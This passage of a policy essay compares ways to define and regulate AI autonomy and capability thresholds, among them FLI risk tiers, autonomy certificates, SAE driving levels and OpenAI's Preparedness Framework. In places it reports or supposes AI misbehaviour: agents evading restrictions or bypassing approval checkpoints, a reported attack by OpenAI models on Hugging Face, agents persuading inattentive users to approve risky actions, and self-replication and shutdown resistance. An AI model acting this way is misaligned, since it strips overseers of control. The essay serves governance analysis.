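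*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the DeepMind scheme highly for stating exactly what role autonomy plays. It rates the levels themselves lower, because the step from human percentiles to levels needs more detail and there is no formal procedure for revising the levels or the benchmarks. Researchers can work around these gaps, but a company facing a fine would quickly use them to contest it.

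### Four systems with no single order

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replaced the two-way split between narrow and general AI with a graded scale. They score an agent on autonomy, efficacy (its power to affect its environment), goal complexity (how well it can break a goal into parts and balance them) and generality. They adapted the autonomy scale from the car industry's levels of driving automation.

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Generality (G) |
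|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Can do no task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task, with direct oversight of the rest | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take over | A family of related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone, but needs input on critical decisions | Several domains that call for different cognitive abilities |
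| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | All human cognitive tasks |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then scored four systems, two of them language models that newer ones have long since overtaken:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Efficacy | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
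| Waymo | A.4 | G.2 | E.4 | GC.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | G.3 | E.3 | GC.4 |
| AlphaGo | A.3 | G.1 | E.1 | GC.2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | G.3 | E.2 | GC.3 |

No single ranking fits both autonomy and generality. Waymo is more autonomous but less general than both Claude and ChatGPT. AlphaGo is also more autonomous and less general than ChatGPT, with a wider gap in generality than Waymo's. The four systems make six pairs, and in three of them the two scales rank the systems in opposite orders, so any single ranking must contradict one of the scales in each of those three pairs.

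A threshold set at G.3 would include both language models but exclude Waymo, which scores highest on autonomy and efficacy, ties for highest on goal complexity, and is unremarkable only on generality. This is the best argument in the table for scoring autonomy and generality separately.

Two researchers assigned these scores by judgement, and they say the field still needs proper metrics for each dimension. AlphaGo and Claude both score A.3, but this may not represent the same degree of autonomy. AlphaGo gets its score because it chooses every move itself but people start the games and deal with technical problems, while Claude gets the same score for carrying out long sequences of actions on a computer. The four systems were also hand-picked as illustrations, so they show that autonomy and generality can vary separately, but not how often they do.

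The scores should also be kept apart because each property calls for a different remedy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that an agent at A.1 may need only periodic review, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a human override. Generality affects how widely a rule should apply, since a narrow agent's problems mostly stay within one sector and its regulator's remit, while a general agent's can spread to other sectors. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check an agent's work. None of these remedies substitutes for another. The ability to override a general model, for example, does little about its knowledge of chemistry. It therefore helps to know which score is high.

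Scores can also change without any new training. Adding tools to a model can raise its efficacy, and adding memory can raise the complexity of the goals it can pursue. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend reassessing each deployment regularly, which would take considerably more work than applying a compute threshold.

### Danger in the combination

The most developed attempt to turn separate scores into legal duties comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and helped fund Burden and Hernández-Orallo's paper. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the institute, explains the reasoning behind it in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, where intelligence means competence at tasks. So far only humans have all three to a high degree, and Aguirre argues that a machine with all three could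 replace people where today's tools only assist them.

Aguirre argues that when an AI system lacks one of the three properties, society can govern its risks as it governs those of other powerful technologies, but that this stops being true when a system has all three. Narrow AI, in this account, has a predictable scope even when its results are surprising. A chess program may play a move that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. A passive system mostly provides information and leaves the action to its user.

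The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) turns this into five risk tiers. A regulator counts how many of the three properties a system has to a "strong" degree.

| Tier | Trigger | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Strong in none | None | None |
| RT1 | Strong in one | None | Safety audits by national authorities, who try to make the system misbehave, both with and without access to its internals |
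| RT2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Official approval of the company's assessment that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| RT3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT4 | More than $10^{27}$ FLOP for training, or more than $10^{20}$ FLOP per second when running | Prohibited | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

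Aguirre's essay contains a slightly less strict version. RT1 requires a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) only where the risk and use warrant one, and RT3 requires a guarantee of bounded risk but not a formal proof.

The institute names financial trading bots and autonomous vehicles as examples of strong autonomy. It says autonomous vehicles are not strongly general, and presumably trading bots are not either. A bot with mediocre results would therefore be in RT1, and national authorities would have to audit it before anyone used it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 would impose no requirements on it, so the audit is a gain for anyone worried about narrow autonomous systems. AlphaFold is also in RT1, because of its intelligence. So is GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that was general but unreliable. OpenAI's o3 is in RT2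 because it is both general and highly competent.

### Counting, multiplying and taking the maximum

Counting the strong properties is only one way to combine three scores. The invented scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how much the result depends on the method. A property counts as strong if it scores 0.7 or higher. The trading bot acts alone and trades a little worse than a good professional. The general agent is strong all round but not outstanding at anything.

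| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Strong properties | Product | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading bot | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.054 | 0.9 |
| AlphaFold | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| General agent | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.512 | 0.8 |

Multiplying the three scores puts the trading bot well below the threshold. A system exactly at the cut-off on all three properties has a product of $0.7^3 = 0.343$, which makes a natural threshold, and the bot scores less than a sixth of that. Even with perfect autonomy and perfect skill, its product would be only $1 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, so no system this narrow can reach the threshold.

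*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* combines its scores in essentially this way, using a weighted geometric mean of ten properties. A zero on any property with nonzero weight makes the total zero, and the paper presents this as an advantage because it penalises lopsided systems. That is reasonable for measuring progress towards AGI, since a lopsided system is further from the goal. But the scale would be a poor measure of danger unless a system that lacks one of the properties is harmless.

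A rule that requires every property at once has the same effect. Aguirre proposes such a rule for liability. Developers would be strictly liable, or liable even without fault, for harm from systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous all at once. A developer could claim an exemption, or safe harbour, by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive. The trading bot is narrow, so its developer would face only ordinary negligence law, even though the safety standards in the same essay would give the bot its own tier.

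*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of requiring both autonomy and generality. It included an agent only if it had autonomy, goal complexity, direct interaction with its environment and generality. The minimum for autonomy was set using both Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale and Feng and colleagues' levels, which are based on the user's role. Agents that work in a single domain, such as legal analysis, were excluded. Of 95 candidates, 30 remained. The rule suited the index's aim of covering the agents with the broadest impact, but a regulator who adopted it would miss trading bots, however autonomous they were.

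Taking the maximum has the opposite fault. It flags the bot at 0.9, but it also flags AlphaFold at 1.0 and ranks both above the general agent, at 0.8. Any system with one high component score gets a high overall score, so the rule does not measure the combination that worries Aguirre.

Counting is a compromise between these two. It covers the bot and still puts the general agent at the top. But it also puts the bot in the same tier as AlphaFold, with the same duties, although the two have almost nothing in common. AlphaFold predicts a protein structure, which a scientist reads and may decide to test, while the bot places orders that move money directly. An auditor of AlphaFold would want to know what a malicious user could learn from it, while an auditor of the bot would want to know how quickly someone could stop it. An auditor can tell from RT1 that one property is strong, but not which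 one. Aguirre's version partly addresses this by making RT1 duties depend on risk and use, but then the judgement about use mostly determines the duties and the count contributes little.

Counting also produces odd results. If the bot got slightly better at trading and its score rose from 0.69 to 0.71, it would move into RT2, and its developer would have to register it and quantify the risk of major harm. But if the firm dismissed the last person watching the bot and its autonomy score rose from 0.7 to 1, its tier and its developer's obligations would stay the same, even though the scheme is meant to take autonomy seriously.

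None of these rules accounts for what a system has access to. A bot trading a thousand dollars gets the same three scores as one trading ten billion. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy measure would separate them if it covered how much money an agent controls as well as the kind of environment it acts in.

The best version of this view may keep the scores separate, at least at first. High autonomy would bring duties to monitor the system and be able to stop it, scaled to what the system can reach. High generality would bring broad tests for dangerous abilities. A system that scored high on both would have both sets of duties, plus any extra ones the combination justified. The trading bot would have only the duties that matched its own scores. This approach adds a layer of duties to the rule in the last row of the opening section's table, and it preserves the information in the separate scores.

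### Where "strong" begins

One objection to the tiers is that nobody has specified where "strong" begins. The Future of Life Institute defines strong autonomy as carrying out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without "significant" human oversight. Strong generality means a wide scope, competence at tasks the developer did not specifically train for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. Strong intelligence has the clearest definition, which is expert-level human performance at the tasks the system does best, but an evaluator still has to choose the experts.

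The institute's own examples show the problem. It lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself several board and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence, but says autonomous vehicles are not strongly general. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, however, mastery of board games is the standard example of G.2, which is also Waymo's score. MuZero's video games may justify a higher score, but a regulator can't tell from the phrase "wide scope" whether they do. MuZero also plays long games unaided. If that counts as carrying out many-step tasks without oversight, MuZero is strong in all three properties, and DeepMind would need a mathematical proof of controllability before releasing a game-playing program.

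Using a published scale would help only if everyone agreed on the level at which strong autonomy begins. If it began at A.4, only Waymo would qualify among the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored. If it began at A.3, AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would also qualify. AlphaGo plays Go at well above expert level, so it would then move from RT1 to RT2, and its developer would have to estimate the probability that it would cause major harm.

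The wording of a definition can matter as much as a difference in level. Aguirre also counts a system as strongly autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" such tasks, a clause the institute's wording lacks. The clause shifts the test towards what a system could do, so a developer can't avoid it by releasing a model without tools and leaving customers to add them. But Aguirre also notes, in a review of AI capabilities, that developers can turn language models into agents by adding software around them, so under this clause o3 might belong in RT3 from the day of its release. That matters because the institute describes neural networks as unverifiable black boxes and hopes that AI will learn to write provably safe code to replace them. Until that happens, RT3 is close to a ban on deployment for any system that runs on a large neural network. Many of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues'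 index would be candidates for RT3, since they had to show both autonomy and generality to be included.

Defenders can fairly answer that laws often start with vague terms, as the EU AI Act did before the Commission added its compute test. The tiers need a comparable test for independent action, and neither Aguirre nor the institute offers one. This is a serious gap in the proposal, but it may be possible to fill.

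### Compute in the top tier

The other objection is that the scheme doesn't use its autonomy, generality and intelligence scores where the stakes are highest. RT4, the tier that prohibits systems outright, depends only on compute. Under the institute's wording, a model that took more than $10^{27}$ FLOP to train would be illegal even if it could only forecast the weather. Aguirre's table refers to a model that "also" exceeds the compute limits, which might mean that it must be in RT3 first, but the text doesn't make this clear.

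Aguirre uses compute here for a practical reason. Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could check a cap on computation through the supply chain and even build the controls into the hardware. They couldn't do either with a generality score. A prohibition that companies have strong reasons to evade needs a trigger that outsiders can verify, and compute is easier to verify than anything else in the proposal.

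The cap also covers computation while the model is running, which the EU's threshold leaves out. Aguirre estimates that models of the GPT-4 generation needed roughly $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ FLOP per second to handle text at human speed. Reasoning models need far more. By his estimate, o3 used $10^{21}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP on each puzzle in a test of abstract reasoning that people solve in 10 to 100 seconds, so matching human speed would take about $10^{20}$ FLOP per second, which is the level of the cap. This addresses part of Caputo's complaint that training thresholds miss the gains from reasoning, but it doesn't account for efficiency. If better methods let a company do the same work with a hundredth of the computation, the cap would have to come down too, and the international agency Aguirre proposes could lower it.

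The compute cap is therefore defensible as a backstop. If regulators misjudge a system's scores, a second limit that fails for different reasons may still catch it. But the cap only helps with very large systems. A trading bot that runs on a few servers will never come near $10^{27}$ FLOP, however much its owner lets it do, so for narrow autonomous systems the scheme depends entirely on someone being able to score autonomy.

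## The case for treating autonomy as a permission set at deployment

Feng and colleagues argue that a system's developer decides how autonomous it is, whereas scoring its autonomy assumes that the amount is fixed. After choosing a model, a set of tools and a computer for the agent to work on, the developer still has to decide how much to involve the user. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can have a lot if its task is simple and well defined. If this is right, a regulator can learn more about autonomy from a product's approval rules than from its model's test results.

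### One research request, five roles

Feng and colleagues illustrate the claim with a user who asks an agent for help working out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent's model can operate a computer through its ordinary windows and menus, and its tools let it browse the web, run code and write documents. The model, tools and request stay the same at all five levels of autonomy, and only the user's role changes.

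At Level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises reports when the user clicks a button, and offers to complete lines of code when the user starts analysing data. It may be able to draw up a research plan, but it leaves that to the user.

A *collaborator* (Level 2) shares the work. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and divides up the tasks, perhaps giving the agent the reading and keeping the data analysis. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. If it starts inventing references, the user can take over.

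At Level 3 the user is a *consultant* and may no longer be able to take over. The agent does most of the planning and the work, but it asks for expert advice, such as which part of the literature to explore. The user can pause the agent and request changes.

At Level 4, the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs permission. The user can specify in advance which actions require approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent shows its plan without inviting comments and chooses its own datasets. If it needs an access key for an analysis tool and the user won't provide one, it finds a way to work without the tool.

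At Level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read an activity log and use an emergency off switch but cannot steer the agent. The agent picks its research questions, analyses the data and rewrites the report several times. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for agents in sealed-off environments and for tasks so complex that human help would make the result worse.

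The example shows that a developer can change the level without changing the model. It doesn't show that every level would work equally well, and Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy. Even so, Staufer and colleagues' index uses the levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, also uses them and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

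### The driving levels

Car engineers had already built a scale based on how driving is divided between person and machine. In SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard for driving automation, a system's level depends on who has to watch the road, who takes over when something goes wrong, and where the system can operate.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who takes over | Where it works |
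|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: System handles steering or speed | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 2: System handles both | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 3: System does all the driving | System | A person who must be ready to respond | Set conditions |
| 4: System does all the driving | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5: System does all the driving | System | System | Anywhere a typical driver could go |

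In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, gives an example of the difference between Levels 3 and 4. A driverless car comes up behind a double-parked vehicle and has to cross a double yellow line to get past. The car is at Level 3 if someone in an operations centre steers it round with a joystick, and at Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the car does the driving.

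Engineers call the set conditions, such as the roads, speeds and weather that the manufacturer designed the system to handle, the operational design domain. These conditions matter so much that the level alone is a poor guide to skill. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather needs far better technology. SAE International acknowledges that the role and the conditions are conceptually separate, and that its scale merges them for simplicity. An accurate description of a system at Levels 1 to 4 has to give both the role and the conditions.

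An SAE level differs from a permission because the manufacturer assigns it according to what it designed the system to do. A Level 4 system on a test vehicle remains at Level 4 even when a test driver has to supervise it. Putting a safety driver back in a robotaxi therefore reduces its permitted autonomy but not its SAE level, so a threshold that copied the SAE levels would not reflect the change.

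### Autonomy certificates

SAE International says that no set of tests can conclusively verify a car's automation level. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to SAE's standard, describes the level and the operating conditions together as the developer's promise to the public. Feng and colleagues want a third party to check the equivalent promise for AI agents.

The proposed autonomy certificate is a digital document stating the highest autonomy level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer gives a certifying body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The certifier could be a government agency, a nonprofit such as METR or a private company. It runs its own tests, then either issues the certificate or asks for changes. The certificate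 stays with the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents can read it.

A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate. For instance, if the developer gives the agent a tool that can alter a database, there are new situations in which the agent should ask for approval, so the developer has to apply again. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster process for minor updates.

The certificates would also help evaluators decide what to test. They could focus on long-term planning in Level 4 or 5 agents and on whether Level 2 or 3 agents consult the user at the right moments. Feng and colleagues think this would improve on company safety frameworks that set thresholds by whether a model can complete a task by itself, such as earning money. Suppose one agent earns money unaided and another can do so only if a user clicks "approve". The risks are similar, but only the first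 agent crosses the threshold. This is a good criticism, and it applies equally to any rule that treats a single approval as a large reduction in autonomy.

### Capability as a ceiling

Feng and colleagues give companies no procedure for choosing among their levels. Zheng and colleagues point this out and provide one in their ExxonMobil framework, which rates capability (C1 to C5) and permission (A1 to A5) separately.

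| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or does simple reasoning when called | Does one small task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Helps people make decisions | Gives advice, and people carry it out |
| 3 | Plans and completes tasks that people define | Carries out multi-step work under supervision |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of individual steps |
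| 5 | Runs entire operations independently | Makes decisions under policies that people set in advance |

Reviewers first assess capability, which sets a ceiling: an agent at C3 can have a permission of A3 at most. They then ask whether the risk at a given permission is acceptable. The company uses a flowchart, but the rule amounts to

$$A_{\max} = \max\{a \le c : R(a) \le R^*\}$$

where $c$ is the capability level, $R(a)$ is the risk of running the system at permission $a$, and $R^*$ is the most risk the company will accept. If even A1 is too risky, the team has to redesign the system before using it.

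One deployed system repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent has one sub-agent locate the gap, another search the logs for the cause and a third start a job to fill in the missing data. Each sub-agent is at C3, but together they can turn a goal into a chain of actions, so Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4. The company runs it at A3, with a person monitoring the results and approving consequential actions, because a badly run repair job could corrupt other data or introduce unnoticed errors. The company could lower the permission to A2 and have people carry out the repairs, without reassessing the system's capability.

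Zheng and colleagues justify A3 partly by arguing that the repairs are reversible. This seems a little optimistic, since people won't reverse errors they don't notice.

A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It is at C3, but the company restricts it to giving advice, which is A2. Its answers are hard to check independently, and nobody can undo a mistake in sizing equipment once the equipment is down a well. The two cases make the procedure clear, but Zheng and colleagues give no figures on errors or accidents, so there is little evidence yet that the procedure makes deployments safer.

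The ceiling doesn't suit simple systems well. Feng and colleagues' unattended calculator would presumably be at C1, so under ExxonMobil's rule it would run only when someone called it, even though it could safely run all night. For a company, that is merely overcautious. A regulator who borrowed the ceiling could make a worse mistake by assuming that simple systems never run unattended, because a careless firm can leave a crude trading program running with no one watching it.

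### One model on both sides of a line

If autonomy is a permission, the duties that depend on it have to apply to a deployment, meaning a particular model with particular tools, users and approval rules. The same model can then be above the threshold in one company and below it in another.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* describes two agents that could run on the same model. One scans new legislation around the clock and posts summaries on an internal dashboard. The other files contracts and writes to official records at every step, while a person watches without approving anything. A threshold for irreversible actions without approval would cover only the second agent. If its owner required approval before each filing, the agent would drop below the threshold without any retraining. The EU's classification of the underlying model as general-purpose would not change.

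The paper also argues that autonomy and reach should limit each other in regulated work. People have fewer chances to correct an agent that acts alone, so it should have access to less. The autonomy threshold could therefore depend on reach, so that duties begin at a lower level of autonomy for an agent that makes payments than for one that only reads.

Such a rule needs no measure of generality, so it can cover a trading bot as easily as a language model. But it comes too late for duties that should start before deployment, such as protecting a powerful model from theft. It also misses harm that people do with a system's help, because a chatbot that only answers questions is at Level 1 regardless of how much it can tell them about nerve agents.

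The rule also has to specify who is responsible. Feng and colleagues focus on the agent's developer, while Zheng and colleagues focus on the organisation that deploys it. In many products, the user can also change the settings. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) examines the UK's Automated Vehicles Act for lessons on liability for AI agents. A law on permissions would probably have to divide the duties, because a hospital that buys an agent can control who approves its actions but may not know how its developer trained it.

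### Authority that shifts, and a permission to withhold

In *Towards Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) agree that risk depends on deployment but doubt that a level assigned on the first day will stay accurate. They propose tracking three things over time: decision authority (who makes the decision), process autonomy (how far the system runs without supervision) and accountability (who answers for mistakes).

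Separating authority from autonomy is useful because a system can gain authority with little change in its autonomy. A bank's fraud detector may run all day without supervision but only flag suspicious payments for a person to review. If the bank lets it decline payments automatically, its process autonomy hardly changes, but it has much more authority and needs stronger safeguards. Authority can also shift without anyone changing a setting. A hospital may introduce a diagnostic system as an adviser, and its doctors may gradually stop overriding it. The system then makes most of the decisions in practice, under rules written for an adviser.

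Engin and Hand would keep fixed categories, such as the EU's risk tiers, as a baseline and adjust oversight within them as the measurements change. They compare this to a bank that scores borrowers continuously but moves its lending threshold with the economy. Banks can test their scores against decades of loan defaults, but Engin and Hand concede that researchers still have to develop validated measures of authority, autonomy and accountability.

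Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the highest level of permission should be off limits. Their scale ranks systems by how much the model controls the flow of a program. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between two paths, picks a tool and its inputs, and decides whether to continue with another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code, and they call it fully autonomous if it can do so "beyond predefined constraints".

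Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give up control. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers decide what code an agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create a security breach that no developer foresaw. They say semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of risk and benefit. Supporters of full autonomy hope it will help explain human intelligence, or see it as part of artificial general intelligence, which they expect to help with problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even a general AI should remain under some human control.

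They reached this conclusion by sorting claims from research papers, product marketing, industry surveys and news stories by the values at stake. This method is a reasonable way to find possible harms, but it doesn't measure how often those harms happen at each level of autonomy, so the link between autonomy and risk still rests more on argument than on measurement.

Mitchell and colleagues' top level also differs from Feng and colleagues' Level 5. A coding agent that writes and runs programs while its user supervises every step could be fully autonomous on the first scale and at Level 2 on the second. A robotaxi that runs fixed software would not reach Mitchell and colleagues' top level, even with nobody in the car. The scope of a ban using Mitchell and colleagues' definition would depend heavily on what counts as a predefined constraint, since coding agents such as Claude Code routinely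 write and run new code.

### Approvals, settings and escapes

A permission that requires human approval provides little protection if the human doesn't read what the agent proposes. Feng and colleagues warn that bored approvers may let through actions they never intended to allow, but leave the problem open. Engin and Hand offer a partial answer: audit how often people override the system. But if doctors override a diagnostic system 1% of the time, they may be careless, or the system may be right 99% of the time. An auditor could find out which by planting known errors and counting how many the doctors catch.

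SAE International's levels describe what a person is supposed to do, so a Level 3 car is still classed as Level 3 when the person who should be ready to take over has fallen asleep. Carmakers deal with inattention separately. Tesla's early system checked for hands on the steering wheel, and some drivers got around it by hanging a weight there, as Wendling noted in her SAE International interview. General Motors' Super Cruise monitors the driver's face and switches off if the driver isn't paying enough attention. A threshold based on permission would need similar checks, and a regulator could reasonably treat a deployment as unsupervised if its owner couldn't show that the approvals were genuine.

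Settings are also easy to change. The certificate partly deals with this because it states a maximum level of autonomy. If a user can turn off approvals in a menu, the developer can hardly prove that the agent will stay at Level 3, so the developer would have to lock the setting or apply for a higher level. That seems fair, though frequent updates could require many renewals. Engin and Hand's continuous monitoring would catch changes sooner, but companies might complain that they never knew which rules applied. Engin and Hand reply that companies would still know the measurements, the current thresholds and the process for revising them. This would reassure a large bank more than a start-up with no compliance department.

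An agent that acts beyond its permission is harder to deal with. ExxonMobil's data-repair system passes the user's identity to every tool, limits how many times an agent can repeat a loop, and keeps logs that nobody can alter. These controls should contain a confused or overeager agent, but they may not contain one that is good at breaking into computers, like the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. Feng and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions, but they have no solution. Mitchell and colleagues call for new methods to verify that agents cannot override human limits, which suggests that existing methods are inadequate.

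*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* distinguishes two types of pause: a checkpoint, where the agent always stops at a fixed step, and an escalation, where the agent decides when to ask for help. Escalations give little protection against an agent with bad judgement or bad aims, so a regulator should give more credit for checkpoints. A checkpoint works only if the agent can't bypass it.

In ExxonMobil's procedure, a more capable system can qualify for a higher permission. But a more capable system may also be better at evading its restrictions, which makes a low permission less reassuring. Before accepting a company's claim that a very capable model only gives advice, a regulator would need evidence of what the model could do if it tried to evade its restrictions.

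## The case for thresholds on specific dangerous capabilities

AI companies mostly base their safety frameworks on the most harmful things a model could do, regardless of what its deployer currently permits. On this view, harm comes from specific abilities, such as breaking into a power company's network or coaching a beginner through making a nerve agent, rather than from autonomy or generality alone, so thresholds should name those abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with a published framework of this kind.

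OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all began with a threshold for autonomy and later demoted it or split it into parts. Their revisions show the problems with treating autonomy as a danger in itself.

### Working backwards from the harm

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI starts from severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It then works out how a model could cause that harm (a "threat model"), identifies the ability the model would need, and sets thresholds on that ability. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new route, and needs safeguards during development.

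| Category | Threshold | What the model can do | Must it act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High | Help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | No |
| Biology and chemistry | Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or use tools to complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle | Only in the second case |
| Cybersecurity | High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important flaws | Largely |
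| Cybersecurity | Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Yes |
| AI self-improvement | High | Help each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | No |
| AI self-improvement | Critical | Outperform human research scientists as an agent, or make AI progress five times as fast for several months | Mostly, since OpenAI equates this level with fully automated research |

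Thresholds on specific capabilities count autonomy only where the threat model requires it, so they can handle two cases that are difficult for a pure autonomy threshold. The first is a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent, which can reach High without taking any action. The second is an unattended calculator, which does not reach any threshold however long it runs.

OpenAI checks whether a model has crossed a threshold by testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, because an attacker might be able to set up the same thing. Its biology tests cover the stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include both advice, such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure, and action, such as ordering materials over the internet. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since someone may later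 find a way to make it perform better.

We can write the rule as

$$\text{safeguards apply if } c_d \ge c_d^* \text{ for at least one } d \in D$$

where $D$ is the list of tracked categories, $c_d$ is the model's capability in category $d$, and $c_d^*$ is the threshold. This is a relative of the maximum rule that made AlphaFold look more dangerous than a strong general agent. It works better here because each $c_d^*$ already marks an ability that could lead to severe harm, whereas a high score for intelligence may mean only that a program is good at folding proteins. The weakness is also easy to see. An ability outside $D$ never affects the result.

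OpenAI (2023) gave a practical reason for separate categories in the first, beta edition of the framework: capabilities in different fields don't necessarily improve at the same rate. Its latest models support this. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are both at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra is at High for self-improvement. A single score might have ranked Astra above Sol, but it wouldn't have shown which extra safeguards Astra needed.

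### How OpenAI took autonomy apart

The 2023 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included model autonomy as one of four tracked risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI tracked autonomy because it would let people run large-scale misuse that adapts to its surroundings and evades attempts to shut it down, and because a model would need it to copy itself off the company's servers, improve itself or acquire resources.

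| Risk level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when someone explicitly tells it to |
| Medium | Reliably complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, such as renting a server or finishing a freelance job, or do well-specified coding tasks on a small practice codebase |
| High | Do open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a real codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement |
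| Critical | Survive and replicate profitably with minimal instruction, or copy itself out past current security, or conduct AI research fully autonomously |

Under these levels, OpenAI would deploy only models that scored Medium or below after safeguards, and would continue developing only those that scored High or below. A model could therefore have been too autonomous to release even if it was harmless in biology and hacking.

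But the scale measures several things at once. The step from Low to Medium depends on stringing actions together, and the step to High on skill at machine learning. Critical covers replication, escape and research, which need different tests and might arrive years apart. It also involves breadth, since OpenAI expected a Critical model to make plans across many domains, from running commands on a computer to hiring freelancers. A narrow coding program could reach Medium through the practice codebase, but it would struggle to replicate profitably without a wider set of skills.

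In April 2025, OpenAI broke the category into three. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the new edition as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The company would now track a capability only if the risk it created met five criteria:

- *Plausible*: there is a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests exist, or the company can build them, that closely track the potential for the harm.
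- *Severe*: the harm reaches the level of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- *Net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

AI self-improvement met the criteria and became a tracked category. OpenAI considered it a distinct risk because progress could become hard to follow and too fast for the company's oversight to catch new dangers. The other two parts became "research categories", which OpenAI studies but doesn't yet set thresholds for. OpenAI said the threat models for these categories were not mature enough, but that the categories might qualify later.

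One of the two is Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. An agent that could run a warehouse for a year without supervision, but couldn't cause any of the listed harms, would have no Long-range Autonomy in OpenAI's sense. The other is Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown, acquires resources and commits crimes that add up to severe harm, without using any tracked capability. It covers some of what the list leaves out, but only once the total damage is severe.

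OpenAI also still includes limited autonomy among its reasons for thinking a model safe. The company says it can guard against a misaligned model by showing that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, or that restricted permissions stop it from doing harm. The first argument concerns autonomous capability and the second concerns permitted autonomy. In 2023, a high autonomy score could block a release, whereas from 2025 a low score could help justify one. The European Commission takes almost the opposite approach, in which safeguards cannot remove a model from its classification.

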